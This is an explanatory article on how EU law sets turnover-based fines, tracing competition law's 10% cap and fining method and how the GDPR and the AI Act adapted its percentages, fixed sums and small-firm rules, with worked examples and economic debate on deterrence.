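# Turnover-based fines in EU law: from competition law to the GDPR and the AI Act

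## How EU competition law calculates and caps a fine

Three European Union laws let public authorities fine a company a percentage of its worldwide sales. The oldest is competition law, which forbids cartels and other agreements that restrict competition (Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU) and the abuse of a dominant market position (Article 102). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it in the largest cases, and national competition authorities handle most of the others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data, and national data protection authorities enforce it. The AI Act sets rules for artificial intelligence. National authorities enforce most of it, while the AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and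 be built into many of other firms' products. The percentage fines in the GDPR and the AI Act are modelled on those in competition law, but the percentages differ.

Turnover means a company's total sales revenue in a financial year, before costs, so a company can have a large turnover and no profit. The cap is the highest fine the law allows, and actual fines are often far lower. EU competition law calls the offender an "undertaking", which means the whole economic unit behind an infringement and may include a parent company and its subsidiaries.

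### The 10% cap and its smaller relatives

The 10% cap dates from 1962. Article 15(2) of Regulation 17, the first enforcement regulation for the competition rules, let the Commission fine an undertaking between 1,000 and 1,000,000 units of account (a forerunner of the euro), or a larger sum of up to 10% of the previous year's turnover. Regulation 1/2003 replaced Regulation 17 on 1 May 2004. Its Article 23(2) keeps the 10% cap but drops the fixed sums (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2009).

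The European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law*, a 2011 factsheet, describes the fining provisions of the two regulations as identical. That is true of the 10% cap but not of the lesser penalties. Under Regulation 17, a company that gave the Commission false information risked a fine of at most 5,000 units of account, a negligible sum for a large firm. Article 23(1) of Regulation 1/2003 ties these penalties to turnover too, allowing fines of up to 1% of total turnover for procedural offences such as misleading answers, incomplete records or broken inspection seals. The Commission fined the energy company E.ON €38 million for a broken seal in 2008. According to the law firm K&L Gates (2025), the Commission first imposed a fine for an incomplete reply to an information request in an antitrust case in September 2025, and the amount was €172,000.

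Under Article 24, the Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with an order. For a company with €5 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about €685,000 a day, so a full year of non-compliance could cost 5% of annual turnover. Once the company complies, the Commission may set a lower total.

The 10% cap is based on the firm's turnover in the business year before the Commission's decision. That may be long after the infringement ended, so the cap rises or falls with any change in the firm's turnover in the meantime. However, the zinc producer Britannia Alloys had sold its business and had no turnover in the year before the decision, and in 2007 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, allowed the Commission to use its last full year of normal trading instead.

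EU judges have given two reasons for the cap. To be proportionate, a fine should bear some relation to the firm's size, and a cap tied to size should prevent fines that a firm foreseeably cannot pay. The cap also limits the Commission's discretion. In a judgment on Article 15(2) that Lexploria, a legal research service, reproduces, the court rejected the complaint that the Commission had unlimited power over fines, citing the 10% ceiling, which it called reasonable given the interests at stake in cartel cases.

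Turnover is a crude measure of how large a fine a firm can survive. A wholesaler with a 2% profit margin would need five years of profit to pay a fine at the cap of 10% of turnover, while a software company with a 30% margin would need four months.

### Whose turnover

Companies disputed early on what "turnover" covered. In *Musique Diffusion française* (case 100/80, 1983), the Commission had fined the hi-fi maker Pioneer and three of its European distributors for obstructing cheaper imports into France. The Court of Justice held that the 10% cap refers to total turnover across all products, because this gives an approximate and imperfect indication of a firm's size and economic power. It also warned the Commission against giving total turnover too much weight when setting the fine, since the goods in question may be a small part of the business. Today, the calculation still starts from the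 sales that the infringement concerned, while the cap is based on the undertaking's total turnover.

In *Akzo Nobel* (C-97/08 P, 2009), a case about a cartel in the feed additive choline chloride, the Court of Justice settled when an "undertaking" includes a parent company. A parent is liable for its subsidiary's infringement if it exercised decisive influence over the subsidiary's conduct on the market. If the parent owns all the shares, the court presumes that influence unless the parent proves otherwise, and parents rarely succeed. The parent is then liable for the fine alongside the subsidiary, and the cap is based on the whole group's turnover. For example, a subsidiary with €50 million in turnover could be fined at most €5 million on its own, but if it belongs to a group with €20 billion in turnover and the parent is liable, the cap is €2 billion.

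In its current account of the method, the European Commission defines the undertaking, for the purpose of the cap, as the highest parent it holds liable plus all that parent's subsidiaries, and it uses their consolidated turnover. If a group bought the offender partway through the infringement, the new parent is not liable for the earlier years. In *YKK* (C-408/12 P, 2014), the Court of Justice ruled that the cap for those years depends on the subsidiary's own turnover.

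### The 2006 Guidelines, step by step

Regulation 1/2003 contains no formula for calculating fines. Article 23(3) requires only that the Commission consider the gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission set out its method in guidelines, first in 1998 and then in 2006. The 1998 guidelines started from a lump sum, above €20 million for a very serious infringement, and added up to 10% of that sum for each year of a long infringement. *Rough justice?*, an article in the Common Market Law Review, calls the 2006 move from lump sums to the undertaking's sales in the affected market a significant change of method. The Commission said in the 2011 factsheet that the old approach produced fines that were too low for large companies, especially in long cartels covering a lot of trade.

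The 2006 method begins with relevant sales, the company's sales of the products or services that the infringement concerned. According to a guide by the law firm Skadden (2015), these are sales within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), normally in the last full business year of the infringement. The Commission counts them before VAT and may give cartel members with similar sales the same basic amount (Competition Policy International, 2021). A global company's sales in America or Asia are therefore normally not included in the starting figure, although they count towards the cap.

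The Commission multiplies relevant sales by a gravity percentage of up to 30%, with cartels starting at 15%, and multiplies the result by the duration in years. For cartels it then adds the entry fee, a single extra 15 to 25% of one year's relevant sales, whatever the cartel's duration. As a formula:

basic amount = (gravity % × one year's relevant sales × years) + (entry fee % × one year's relevant sales)

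Multiplying by the number of years assumes that a two-year infringement does twice the damage of a one-year infringement. The entry fee has the most effect on short cartels. Without it, the members of a cartel that collapsed after three months would face only a small fine, and the Commission wants to deter firms from even trying one. The fee is optional for other serious infringements.

The Commission then adjusts the basic amount for the particular company. For a repeat offender, it can add up to 100% of the basic amount for each earlier infringement. It also raises the fine for a ringleader or a company that obstructed the investigation, and lowers it for a company that played a very limited role or whose conduct was encouraged by legislation or public authorities.

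The Commission can then increase the fine further to deter infringements. Point 30 of the Guidelines allows an increase for an undertaking with a particularly large turnover beyond the relevant sales, on the theory that a fine large enough to hurt a smaller rival would have little effect on a much larger company. Point 31 allows the Commission to raise the fine above the company's illegal gain where it can estimate that gain. The cap still applies to both increases.

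The Commission applies the cap only at this stage. It does not work down from the cap, so a fine of 3% of turnover does not mean that it judged the offence to be three-tenths as serious as the worst possible. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (C-189/02 P, 2005), companies in a district-heating pipe cartel objected that the Commission had worked with intermediate sums above 10% of their turnover, so that later reductions made little or no difference to what they paid. The Court of Justice rejected the objection because only the final amount has to respect the limit. The limit has a purpose separate from gravity and duration, and when it applies, the company pays less than the fine its conduct would otherwise have justified.

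The Commission applies reductions for cooperation after the cap. The first cartel member to bring it sufficient evidence can escape the fine entirely, later ones can get up to 50% off, and a company that settles gets another 10% off. Applying the cap first preserves the incentive to cooperate for companies whose calculated fines far exceed it. A company with a calculated fine of twelve times the cap pays half the cap after a 50% reduction. If the reduction came first, it would still pay the full cap and gain nothing by cooperating.

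The last step is a possible reduction for inability to pay, which the Commission grants only in exceptional circumstances. The company has to show that the fine would seriously threaten its viability, that insolvency would destroy much of the value of its assets, and that there are specific economic and social circumstances.

### Two members of one cartel

Suppose two companies belong to the same cartel for five years, each with relevant sales of €100 million a year. The Commission sets the gravity percentage and the entry fee at 20% each and finds no aggravating or mitigating circumstances. One company sells only the cartel product, while the other is a conglomerate with a total turnover of €5 billion.

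| | Specialist | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% × €100 million × 5 years | €100 million | €100 million |
| Entry fee: 20% × €100 million | €20 million | €20 million |
| Amount before the cap | €120 million | €120 million |
| Total turnover | €100 million | €5 billion |
| Cap (10%) | €10 million | €500 million |
| Fine | €10 million | €120 million |
| Fine as a share of total turnover | 10% | 2.4% |

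The two firms did the same thing for the same time on the same scale, but because of the cap the specialist pays €10 million and the other firm pays €120 million. Most of the calculation has no effect on the specialist's fine. A 30% reduction for a minor role would lower its figure before the cap to €84 million, and a cartel lasting only one year would lower it to €40 million, but it would still pay €10 million in either case. If a holding company with €5 billion in turnover owned the specialist outright, however, the cap would rise to €500 million and the fine to €120 million.

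In a 2014 case about a cartel among envelope makers, most of the members sold little besides envelopes, so nearly all of their fines would have reached the cap regardless of what each member had done. The Commission used point 37 of the Guidelines, which allows it to depart from the normal method, and reduced the fines so that some differences between them remained. The EU's General Court later annulled one of those fines because the Commission had not explained its arithmetic well enough.

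### Google's fines against the cap

Very large, diversified firms rarely come near the cap. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own services in online advertising technology. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported revenue of $350 billion for 2024, or about €323 billion at that year's average exchange rate, so the cap was roughly €32 billion. The fine was about 0.9% of turnover. Google said it would appeal.

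Appeals against Commission fines can take years. In July 2018, the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, about 4.4% of Alphabet's turnover in the preceding year, over its Android phone software. The General Court reduced the fine to about €4.1 billion in 2022, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 2 July 2026, ending an eight-year case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*).

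Article 31 of Regulation 1/2003 gives the judges full power to cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In 2011 the Commission could claim that over 90% of the value of its fines survived appeal. Since then the General Court has annulled fines of about €1 billion each on Intel and Qualcomm, and in 2024 it annulled a €1.49 billion fine on Google over its AdSense contracts with publishers. The Google fine may be partly reinstated. On 12 November 2026 Advocate General Juliane Kokott concluded, in a non-binding opinion to the Court of Justice, that the General Court had been wrong to demand contract-by-contract checks. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU adviser says court was wrong to scrap Google's €1.49bn AdSense fine*, the fine would have to be reduced even if the judges follow Kokott.

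### The reform of Regulation 1/2003

The Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, but the options it has published so far would not change the 10% cap, the 1% cap or the daily penalties. The European Commission's *Call for evidence for an impact assessment* (2025) lists options such as orders to preserve data, inspections that reach records wherever a company stores them, a power to summon witnesses, faster interim measures and simpler access to case files. The summary of 73 consultation responses in Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026) does not mention fines either. A new duty to preserve data would presumably need a penalty for breaching it, and the obvious place to add one is Article 23(1), which lists the breaches subject to the 1% cap.

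According to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025), the Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026, with agreement among member states to follow from 2027. On that timetable, the current caps stay in force until at least 2027.

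## What a turnover cap does to deterrence

### Becker's condition

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A calculating firm compares its gain from breaking the law (G) with the expected fine, which is the fine (F) multiplied by the probability that an authority detects the infringement and punishes it (p). The firm obeys the law if

p × F > G, or equivalently F > G/p.

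If authorities catch one cartel in five, the fine has to exceed five times the gain to deter cartels. A fine that only takes back the profits of those caught leaves cartels profitable on average.

Becker himself would have set the fine at the harm to others divided by p, and William Landes applied that rule to antitrust in 1983. The choice between harm and gain matters when the offender gains more than everyone else loses. Suppose an agreement between two rivals saves them €80 million and costs their customers €60 million. A gain-based fine would deter the agreement, while a harm-based fine would let the rivals go ahead and pay, which Landes would accept because the agreement leaves society €20 million better off.

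In *Optimal Antitrust Fines* (2006), Wouter Wils, a Commission official, argued for basing fines on the gain from a cartel rather than the harm it causes. In his view, the law prohibits cartels outright rather than allowing them for a fee. Article 101 already exempts agreements whose benefits outweigh their restrictions, so the fine does not need to repeat that weighing. A gain-based fine also only has to exceed a minimum, while a harm-based one has to be accurate. On this approach, the optimal fine is the lowest payment that deters completely, as VoxEU's *Do European fines deter price fixing* defines it.

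An ordinary cartel's customers lose more than the cartel gains, so a fine above the harm is also above the gain. Some customers pay the cartel's higher price, while others stop buying altogether and lose out without adding to the cartel's earnings.

### The two cartel members again

The specialist and the conglomerate in the earlier example each sold €100 million of the cartel product a year for five years. If the cartel raised each firm's profit by 10% of those sales, each gained €50 million. With a 15% chance of detection over the cartel's whole life, a fine would have to exceed €333 million for the expected fine to outweigh that gain. The expected fine is €18 million for the conglomerate, which faces a fine of €120 million, and €1.5 million for the specialist, whose fine is capped at €10 million.

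Both fines are too low, for different reasons. The conglomerate's cap is €500 million, so the Commission could legally impose a sufficient fine, but its formula produces a smaller one. The specialist's cap limits its fine to a fifth of its gain, so it would profit even if the Commission caught every cartel. If a cartel earns a single-product firm 10% of its sales each year, about one year's gain covers the largest possible fine.

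The cap does limit fines in practice. Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2013) found in *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* that fines reached the legal maximum in four of 13 especially large cartel cases. In the hydrogen peroxide cartel, the cap reduced the fine for Solexis, a chemical company with a turnover of €256 million, from €31 million to €25.6 million.

### Thin margins and prices above the monopoly level

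Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, see no reason why one of the two firms should pay more for the same offence because it also sells other things. They add that the cap could in principle discourage firms from entering new markets, but doubt that many firms choose their markets with antitrust fines in mind. Most of the paper covers problems that arise before the cap applies, when the authority calculates the fine from relevant sales.

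Revenue is a weak indicator of profit. Bageri and colleagues compared the two at companies that the Commission had fined. The ratio of total revenue to profit was 5.8 at Nippon Electric Glass, 12 at Exxon Mobil, 91.7 at the refiner Unipetrol and 117.4 at Panasonic. If two cartels each earn €10 million, one on sales of €58 million and the other on sales of €1,174 million, a fine of 20% of sales costs the first €11.6 million and the second about €235 million, the twenty-fold difference that Bageri and colleagues report. However, the ratios come from company-wide accounts, and a company's ordinary margin may be a poor guide to what it earned from a particular cartel, so the twenty-fold figure is better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

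The other problem concerns prices. Suppose a cartel faces a 40% chance of a fine equal to 30% of its revenue. It expects to lose 12 cents of every euro it takes in, but it still pays the full cost of production. In the model, the cartel therefore picks the output at which

marginal revenue = c / (1 − βφ),

where c is the cost of producing one more unit, β the probability of a fine and φ the share of revenue that the fine takes. With β = 0.4 and φ = 0.3, the cartel behaves as if its costs had risen by almost 14%. It sells less and charges more than a monopolist would. A fine on profit has no such effect, because the price that maximises profit also maximises 88% of profit.

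The paper simulates a market where the unit cost is 30 and the monopoly price is 65. The revenue fine raises the price to about 67. With a 40% chance of a fine, this small increase reduces consumer surplus, the difference between what consumers would be willing to pay and what they do pay, by 11.35%, or by 7.78% if the authority stops the cartel after 70% of its natural life. Under the same 70% assumption, the loss falls to 3.73% at a 20% chance of a fine and 1.83% at a 10% chance. The harm is greatest at middling levels of enforcement, where the expected fine is large enough to influence prices but too small to stop the cartel. The incentive to raise prices should mostly disappear for a firm that is sure to hit the cap, like the specialist, because its fine depends on turnover in a later year, when the cartel has usually ended.

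The 2006 Guidelines, which tied fines to sales, offer a rough test of this theory. If it is right, cartels that survived the change should have raised their prices. Haucap, Karacuka and Inke (2025), in *An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines*, used a database of about 1,300 cartels from 1990 to 2017 and found that the Guidelines seem to have lowered overcharges (the amounts by which cartels raise prices) in the EU. The finding is tentative because the overcharges in the database are themselves estimates, drawn from sources as different as court decisions and historical case studies. Still, it suggests that the perverse effect on prices is either small or outweighed by the general effect of higher fines.

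### Bankruptcy as a reason for the cap

The usual defence of a cap is that bankrupting a firm leaves the market with one fewer competitor. Bageri and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Buccirossi and Spagnolo, argue that a fine that ruins one firm may stop cartels from forming in many other industries, and that the competition preserved there should count too. Bankruptcy also need not close the factory. If the procedure works well, new owners take over the business, and they may have fewer ties to the old conspirators. Sparing firms that cannot pay would also give cartel members a reason to take on more debt.

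Wils gives more weight to the costs of bankruptcy, which fall on employees, suppliers, customers, creditors and the tax authorities as well as on the shareholders and managers whom the fine is supposed to deter. The strength of the second objection depends on how quickly a country's insolvency courts work, and they are not always quick. Protecting firms from bankruptcy may be a good aim, but Houba, Motchenkova and Wen (2011), in *Antitrust Enforcement and Marginal Deterrence*, built that protection into a model of repeated collusion and found that it guarantees cartels abnormal profits.

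If a cap is politically unavoidable, Bageri and colleagues would link it to the cartel's profit or to consumers' losses. American law does something similar, setting the maximum fine at $100 million, twice the offenders' gain or twice the victims' loss, whichever is greatest.

### The case for turnover

Turnover is a practical basis for fines because an authority can look it up. Stelmokaitis (2026) points out in *Can Competition Fines Deter Infringers?* that a firm expecting a fine on its gains could take on unnecessary costs to make those gains look smaller. Revenue is much harder to disguise, and the authority does not have to reconstruct the firm's costs. Relevant sales also grow with the firm's part in the affected market, so they roughly track how much damage its participation could do.

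Bageri and colleagues reply that economists can now estimate illegal profits reasonably well, as they regularly do in damages cases. This seems too confident. A cartel's illegal profit depends on the price that would have prevailed without the cartel, which nobody observed. As Allain and colleagues explain, that price could lie almost anywhere between the competitive price and the monopoly price, because a few firms that watch one another closely can keep prices high without communicating. Under a gain-based rule, every appeal would include an argument about that price.

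Maes (2026), in *Essays on Enforcement Effects and Market Distortions in Competition Policy*, reviewed the competing methods and preferred a compromise: a fine on revenue whose percentage rises with the overcharge. This removes the incentive to raise prices in order to shrink sales. The authority would still have to estimate the overcharge, but Maes considers the extra burden of proof proportionate.

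### Do the Commission's fines deter?

Checking Becker's condition against real fines requires the probability of detection, which can only be estimated because nobody knows how many cartels stay hidden. Stelmokaitis's literature review finds estimates from 10% to 33%, with several authors settling on about 15%.

These figures do not all measure the same thing. According to Allain and colleagues, the range of 10 to 33% comes from early studies of the chance that an authority detects a cartel at any point in its life. The figure of about 15% comes largely from Bryant and Eckard (1991), who studied price-fixing cartels that the US Department of Justice indicted between 1961 and 1988. They used the cartels' durations to estimate that the chance of detection in a given year was at most 13 to 17% for cartels that were eventually caught. A 15% chance of detection each year amounts to a chance of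 about 56% over five years (1 − 0.85⁵).

The difference changes the result for one of the two firms:

| | Specialist | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the cartel | €50 million | €50 million |
| Fine | €10 million | €120 million |
| Expected fine, 15% chance over the whole five years | €1.5 million | €18 million |
| Expected fine, 15% chance each year | €5.6 million | €67 million |

On the yearly reading, the conglomerate's fine deters. The specialist's does not on either reading.

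Allain and colleagues use the yearly detection rate and model a cartel whose members decide each year whether to stay. Staying brings one more year's extra profit and one more year's risk of a fine. A member does better to leave once the fine exceeds the yearly gain divided by the yearly chance of detection, and a single departure ends the cartel. If that chance is 15%, a fine of 6.67 times one year's gain is enough, however long the cartel has lasted. For the firms in the example, that is about €67 million instead of €333 million. If a member can also escape its own fine by reporting the others, the multiple falls to 5.67.

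Some of the model's assumptions make cartels easier to sustain, since firms are very patient and gain almost nothing by undercutting one another. But it also assumes that a firm can leave the cartel without penalty. In practice, the Commission can fine a former member until the limitation period runs out, which makes joining riskier and leaving quietly less attractive.

With this benchmark, Allain and colleagues examined the Commission's cartel decisions from 2005 to 2010 and concluded that a majority of the fines were high enough to deter. On average the fines exceeded the deterrent level, although they varied widely. The decisions covered 301 firms, but only 121 had usable sales figures, and for about two-thirds of those the researchers had to use the midpoint of a published range. Where possible, they also used the amount before adjustments and leniency reductions, which the Commission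 calculates before applying the cap, so the results reflect the formula more than what capped firms finally paid. The journal version needed a corrigendum in 2016, which is another reason not to rely on the exact proportion.

Other economists reached the opposite conclusion. Combe and Monnier argued in *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (2011), subtitled "The Myth of Overenforcement", that the Commission's fines were too low. Allain, Boyer and Ponssard's *The Determination of Optimal Fines in Cartel Cases* (2011) is subtitled "The Myth of Underdeterrence". Smuda (2014), whose work Haucap and colleagues review, found that European cartels overcharged by an average of about 21% of the selling price and judged fines insufficient, but most of those cartels predate the 2006 Guidelines. PYMNTS's *US academics say cartel fines must quintuple to become effective* reports John Connor and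 Robert Lande's estimate that US fines would have to be five times as high, assuming authorities catch about 30% of cartels. Bruegel's *Do European Union fines deter price-fixing?* (2013) was more cautious. It found no case for reducing EU fines, though it acknowledged that high fines have costs.

Whichever side of this disagreement is right, a fine of 10% of turnover would deter few cartels among single-product firms. Even on the benchmark of Allain and colleagues, with a yearly detection rate of 15%, it deters only cartels that earn less than 1.5% of sales a year, and few firms would form a cartel for so little.

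### Costs beyond the fine

The fine is only part of what detection costs a company. Maes studied share prices around some 700 cartel events, including dawn raids, infringement decisions and appeals. The shares of the firms involved fell significantly, and the size of the fine explained only part of the fall. Investors may also have expected damages claims, legal costs or harm to the firms' reputations. But some of the fall presumably reflects the end of the cartel's profits. Losing an illegal profit is not a penalty, so the whole fall cannot be counted as F in Becker's condition.

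The 10% cap does not apply to damages, which can matter a great deal, especially since a 2014 EU directive made it easier for victims to sue. If customers recovered €50 million from the specialist, detection would cost it €60 million in total. At a 56% chance of detection, its expected cost would be about €33 million, much closer to its €50 million gain but still below it.

Reputational losses are harder to add in. Stelmokaitis cites research in which Karpoff and colleagues estimated these losses at more than seven times the fine, but they studied American companies that had falsified their accounts. Investors may worry less when they learn that a company overcharged its customers through a cartel than when they learn that they cannot trust its figures.

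### Firms that cannot pay and managers who do not pay

Abolishing the cap would not make the specialist pay €333 million, which is more than three years of its sales. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell analysed offenders that are judgment-proof, meaning that their assets are too small to pay for the harm they may cause. If the specialist has €30 million in assets, a fine of €333 million costs it no more than a fine of €30 million. At a 15% chance of detection, its expected loss is at most €4.5 million, however high the legal maximum. Firms can also make themselves judgment-proof on purpose by borrowing or keeping assets elsewhere. The problem is smaller where a solvent parent is liable for the fine, as in EU competition law.

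The people who form a cartel also do not necessarily suffer when the company is fined. A sales manager may meet the target, collect the bonus and change jobs years before the fine is imposed. Stelmokaitis notes that mid-level employees often commit infringements without knowing the law or the size of the fines, and that the present regime does not hold them responsible. A company fine affects them only indirectly, if the owners respond by supervising staff better. Ginsburg and Wright (2010) consider ever-higher corporate fines misguided for this reason. They want penalties for the individuals responsible, including debarment, which bars a person from certain positions.

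Some evidence suggests that cartel members weigh the gains against the risk of punishment. Bos, Davies, Harrington and Ormosi (2018) compared illegal cartels with legal ones and found fewer very low and very high overcharges among the illegal ones. Stelmokaitis interprets this as a sign that firms avoid cartels too unprofitable to justify the fine and price increases large enough to attract attention. The pattern fits Becker's condition, but it covers only cartels that formed, so it cannot show how many potential members never made this calculation.

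### Unclear rules and mistaken authorities

Higher fines are an improvement for price-fixing, which has almost no redeeming features, but competition law also covers conduct that may be harmless or useful, such as some loyalty discounts by a dominant firm. Economists call it overdeterrence when the risk of a fine discourages such conduct. Suppose a lawful discount scheme would earn a company €5 million, and its lawyers see a 5% chance that an authority will wrongly condemn it. With a possible fine of €120 million, the expected fine is €6 million, more than the scheme would earn. The company drops the scheme, and its customers lose the discount.

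Bageri and colleagues discuss a model by Katsoulacos and Ulph (2012) in which firms cannot tell whether an authority will judge their conduct harmful. In some cases, the best fine in this model is zero. Bageri and colleagues doubt that this matters for hardcore cartels, whose members know what they are doing.

For those cartels, mistakes are a reason for higher fines. If an innocent firm runs a risk q of a wrongful fine, obeying the law no longer removes all risk of being fined, and the condition for deterrence becomes (p − q) × F > G. With p at 15% and q at 5%, the fine needed to deter a €50 million gain rises from €333 million to €500 million. An authority that often errs therefore needs larger fines to stop cartels, but those fines also do more damage where the rules are unclear.

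The cap limits that damage, but mainly for specialised firms. A company whose fine cannot exceed €10 million would expect to lose €500,000 on the discount scheme and would go ahead with it, while a conglomerate facing €120 million would not.

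## What the GDPR and the AI Act copied and what they changed

The GDPR and the AI Act copied competition law's practice of setting fines as a share of worldwide turnover and counting the turnover of the whole undertaking. They could not copy the rest of the method, which starts from sales of the cartel product, because a company that leaks its customers' records or skips a safety check on an AI system has no equivalent sales to start from.

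### Bargaining over the percentages

In January 2012 the Commission proposed a top GDPR fine of €1 million or 2% of turnover, although a draft leaked a few weeks earlier had set the percentage at 5%. The European Parliament voted for 5% in 2014. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, stayed at 2%, and in December 2015 the institutions settled on 4%. The AI Act's top percentage moved less, from 6% in the Commission's proposal to 7% in Parliament's version and the final law.

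| Law and stage | Fixed sum | Share of turnover | Turnover at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Commission (2012) | €1 million | 2% | €50 million |
| GDPR, Parliament (2014) | €100 million | 5% | €2 billion |
| GDPR, final (2016) | €20 million | 4% | €500 million |
| AI Act, Commission (2021) | €30 million | 6% | €500 million |
| AI Act, Parliament (2023) | €40 million | 7% | €571 million |
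| AI Act, final (2024) | €35 million | 7% | €500 million |

The Commission proposed maximum fines of 2% of turnover for the GDPR and 6% for the AI Act, and Parliament voted for 5% and 7%. The Commission did not explain its figures in the memoranda that accompanied its proposals, and Parliament did not explain its own in the texts it adopted. The general aim was for fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Nobody tied a percentage to the gains from an offence or the chance of detection, so the figures look like the result of bargaining.

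The AI Act's top percentage rose during the negotiations, but the percentage for most breaches fell. The Commission had proposed 4% for most breaches and 6% for using poor data to build high-risk systems. The final law sets 3% for both.

### The tiers in Articles 83 and 99

Article 83 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) sets two tiers of fines. Paragraph 4 allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for breaches of organisational duties, such as keeping data secure and reporting leaks. Paragraph 5 allows up to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles (including the need for a legal basis, such as consent), of people's rights to see and erase their data, and of the rules on sending data abroad. Paragraph 6 applies the higher tier to organisations that disobey an authority's order.

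The AI Act has three tiers in Article 99, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with this year's changes:

- up to €35 million or 7% for practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent;
- up to €15 million or 3% for most other duties, including those of companies that build or use high-risk systems, for example in hiring;
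- up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or incomplete information, the same percentage as for misleading answers in competition law.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act borrowed from competition law again. It lets the AI Office impose Article 99 fines for certain AI systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can also impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, the same rate as in Regulation 1/2003.

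### The fixed sum

Competition law caps fines at a percentage of turnover. The GDPR and the AI Act add a fixed sum, and the cap is normally whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million in both GDPR tiers and the AI Act's upper two tiers, and at €750 million in the AI Act's lowest tier.

Below that point the fixed sum sets the cap, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller firms. A company with €100 million in turnover can face a GDPR fine of up to €20 million, or 20% of its turnover, while competition law would cap the fine at €10 million. The GDPR's cap is higher than competition law's for firms with turnover below €200 million and lower for firms above it.

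A fixed sum makes sense where the damage does not grow with sales. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national data protection authorities, gives the example of a dating app with a turnover of €500,000 that sells its users' sensitive data. A cap of 4% of turnover alone would limit the fine to €20,000. The fixed sum also covers bodies with no turnover, such as municipalities, unless national law exempts them. However, it does not help authorities collect from a firm without enough assets to pay.

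The AI Act reverses the rule for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including start-ups, whose cap is the lower of the two figures in all three tiers. *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, defines an SME as a company with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €10 million, the cap for a prohibited practice is €700,000 instead of €35 million.

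In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended the lower-of rule to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown SME status but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The stated reason is that they face burdens similar to those of SMEs and should be able to grow without a sudden jump in obligations. The extension does not apply to prohibited practices, which CMS reads as a deliberate signal.

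The exception also creates jumps in the maximum fine. When a company with a turnover of €50 million hires its 250th employee and becomes a small mid-cap, its maximum fine for prohibited practices rises from €3.5 million to €35 million. For breaches of most other duties, a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum fine of €3 million, which rises to €15 million if the company outgrows that category.

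### The cap as a measuring scale

The GDPR contains no small-firm rule and no formula. The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023) supply a method, and they cite the 10% cap of Regulation 1/2003 as a precedent for the GDPR's maximums. But they use the cap very differently. The Commission calculates a cartel fine from relevant sales and checks it against the cap near the end. A data protection authority starts from the cap and takes a share of it:

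- up to 10% for an infringement of low seriousness;
- 10 to 20% for medium seriousness;
- 20 to 100% for high seriousness.

One of the EDPB's examples is a social media company with a turnover of €200 million that has sold its users' sensitive data. Four per cent of its turnover is only €8 million, so the cap is the fixed sum of €20 million. The authority rates the infringement as highly serious, which gives a range of €4 million to €20 million, and picks €10 million. To adjust for the company's size, the Guidelines suggest keeping 15 to 50% of the €10 million when turnover is between €100 million and €250 million. The authority keeps 40%, so the starting amount is €4 million, or 2% of turnover.

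The authority then raises or lowers the figure to reflect the company's conduct, including earlier infringements, cooperation and any profit from the breach. It makes sure the result is below the cap and, finally, asks whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. At this stage it may apply a multiplier for deterrence, or reduce the fine for inability to pay under a test the EDPB took from the Commission's cartel guidelines.

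The size adjustment largely cancels the effect of the fixed sum. At the top of each of the EDPB's size bands, the share of the starting amount that the authority may keep equals the firm's turnover divided by €500 million, which gives 10% at €50 million, 20% at €100 million and 50% at €250 million. The fine for a firm at one of these points can therefore start from the same percentage of turnover as the fine for a very large firm. However, authorities do not have to make the adjustment, and the legal cap for these firms stays at €20 million.

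Suppose the specialist and the conglomerate from the cartel example commit the same data protection offence, one of medium seriousness in the higher GDPR tier, and the authority fines each company 15% of its cap.

| | Specialist | Conglomerate |
|---|---|---|
| Total turnover | €100 million | €5 billion |
| Cap | €20 million | €200 million |
| 15% of the cap | €3 million | €30 million |
| After the size adjustment (20% for the specialist) | €600,000 | €30 million |
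| Share of turnover | 0.6% | 0.6% |

In the cartel example, the conglomerate and the specialist had equal fines before the cap, but if both commit the same data protection offence, the conglomerate's starting amount is fifty times the specialist's because its turnover is fifty times as large.

The level of the cap therefore matters more under the GDPR than in competition law. Doubling competition law's 10% cap would double the specialist's cartel fine and leave the conglomerate's unchanged. Under the EDPB's method, doubling the GDPR's percentage doubles the starting amount for every large firm, so the move from 2% to 4% during the negotiations affected far more than the worst cases.

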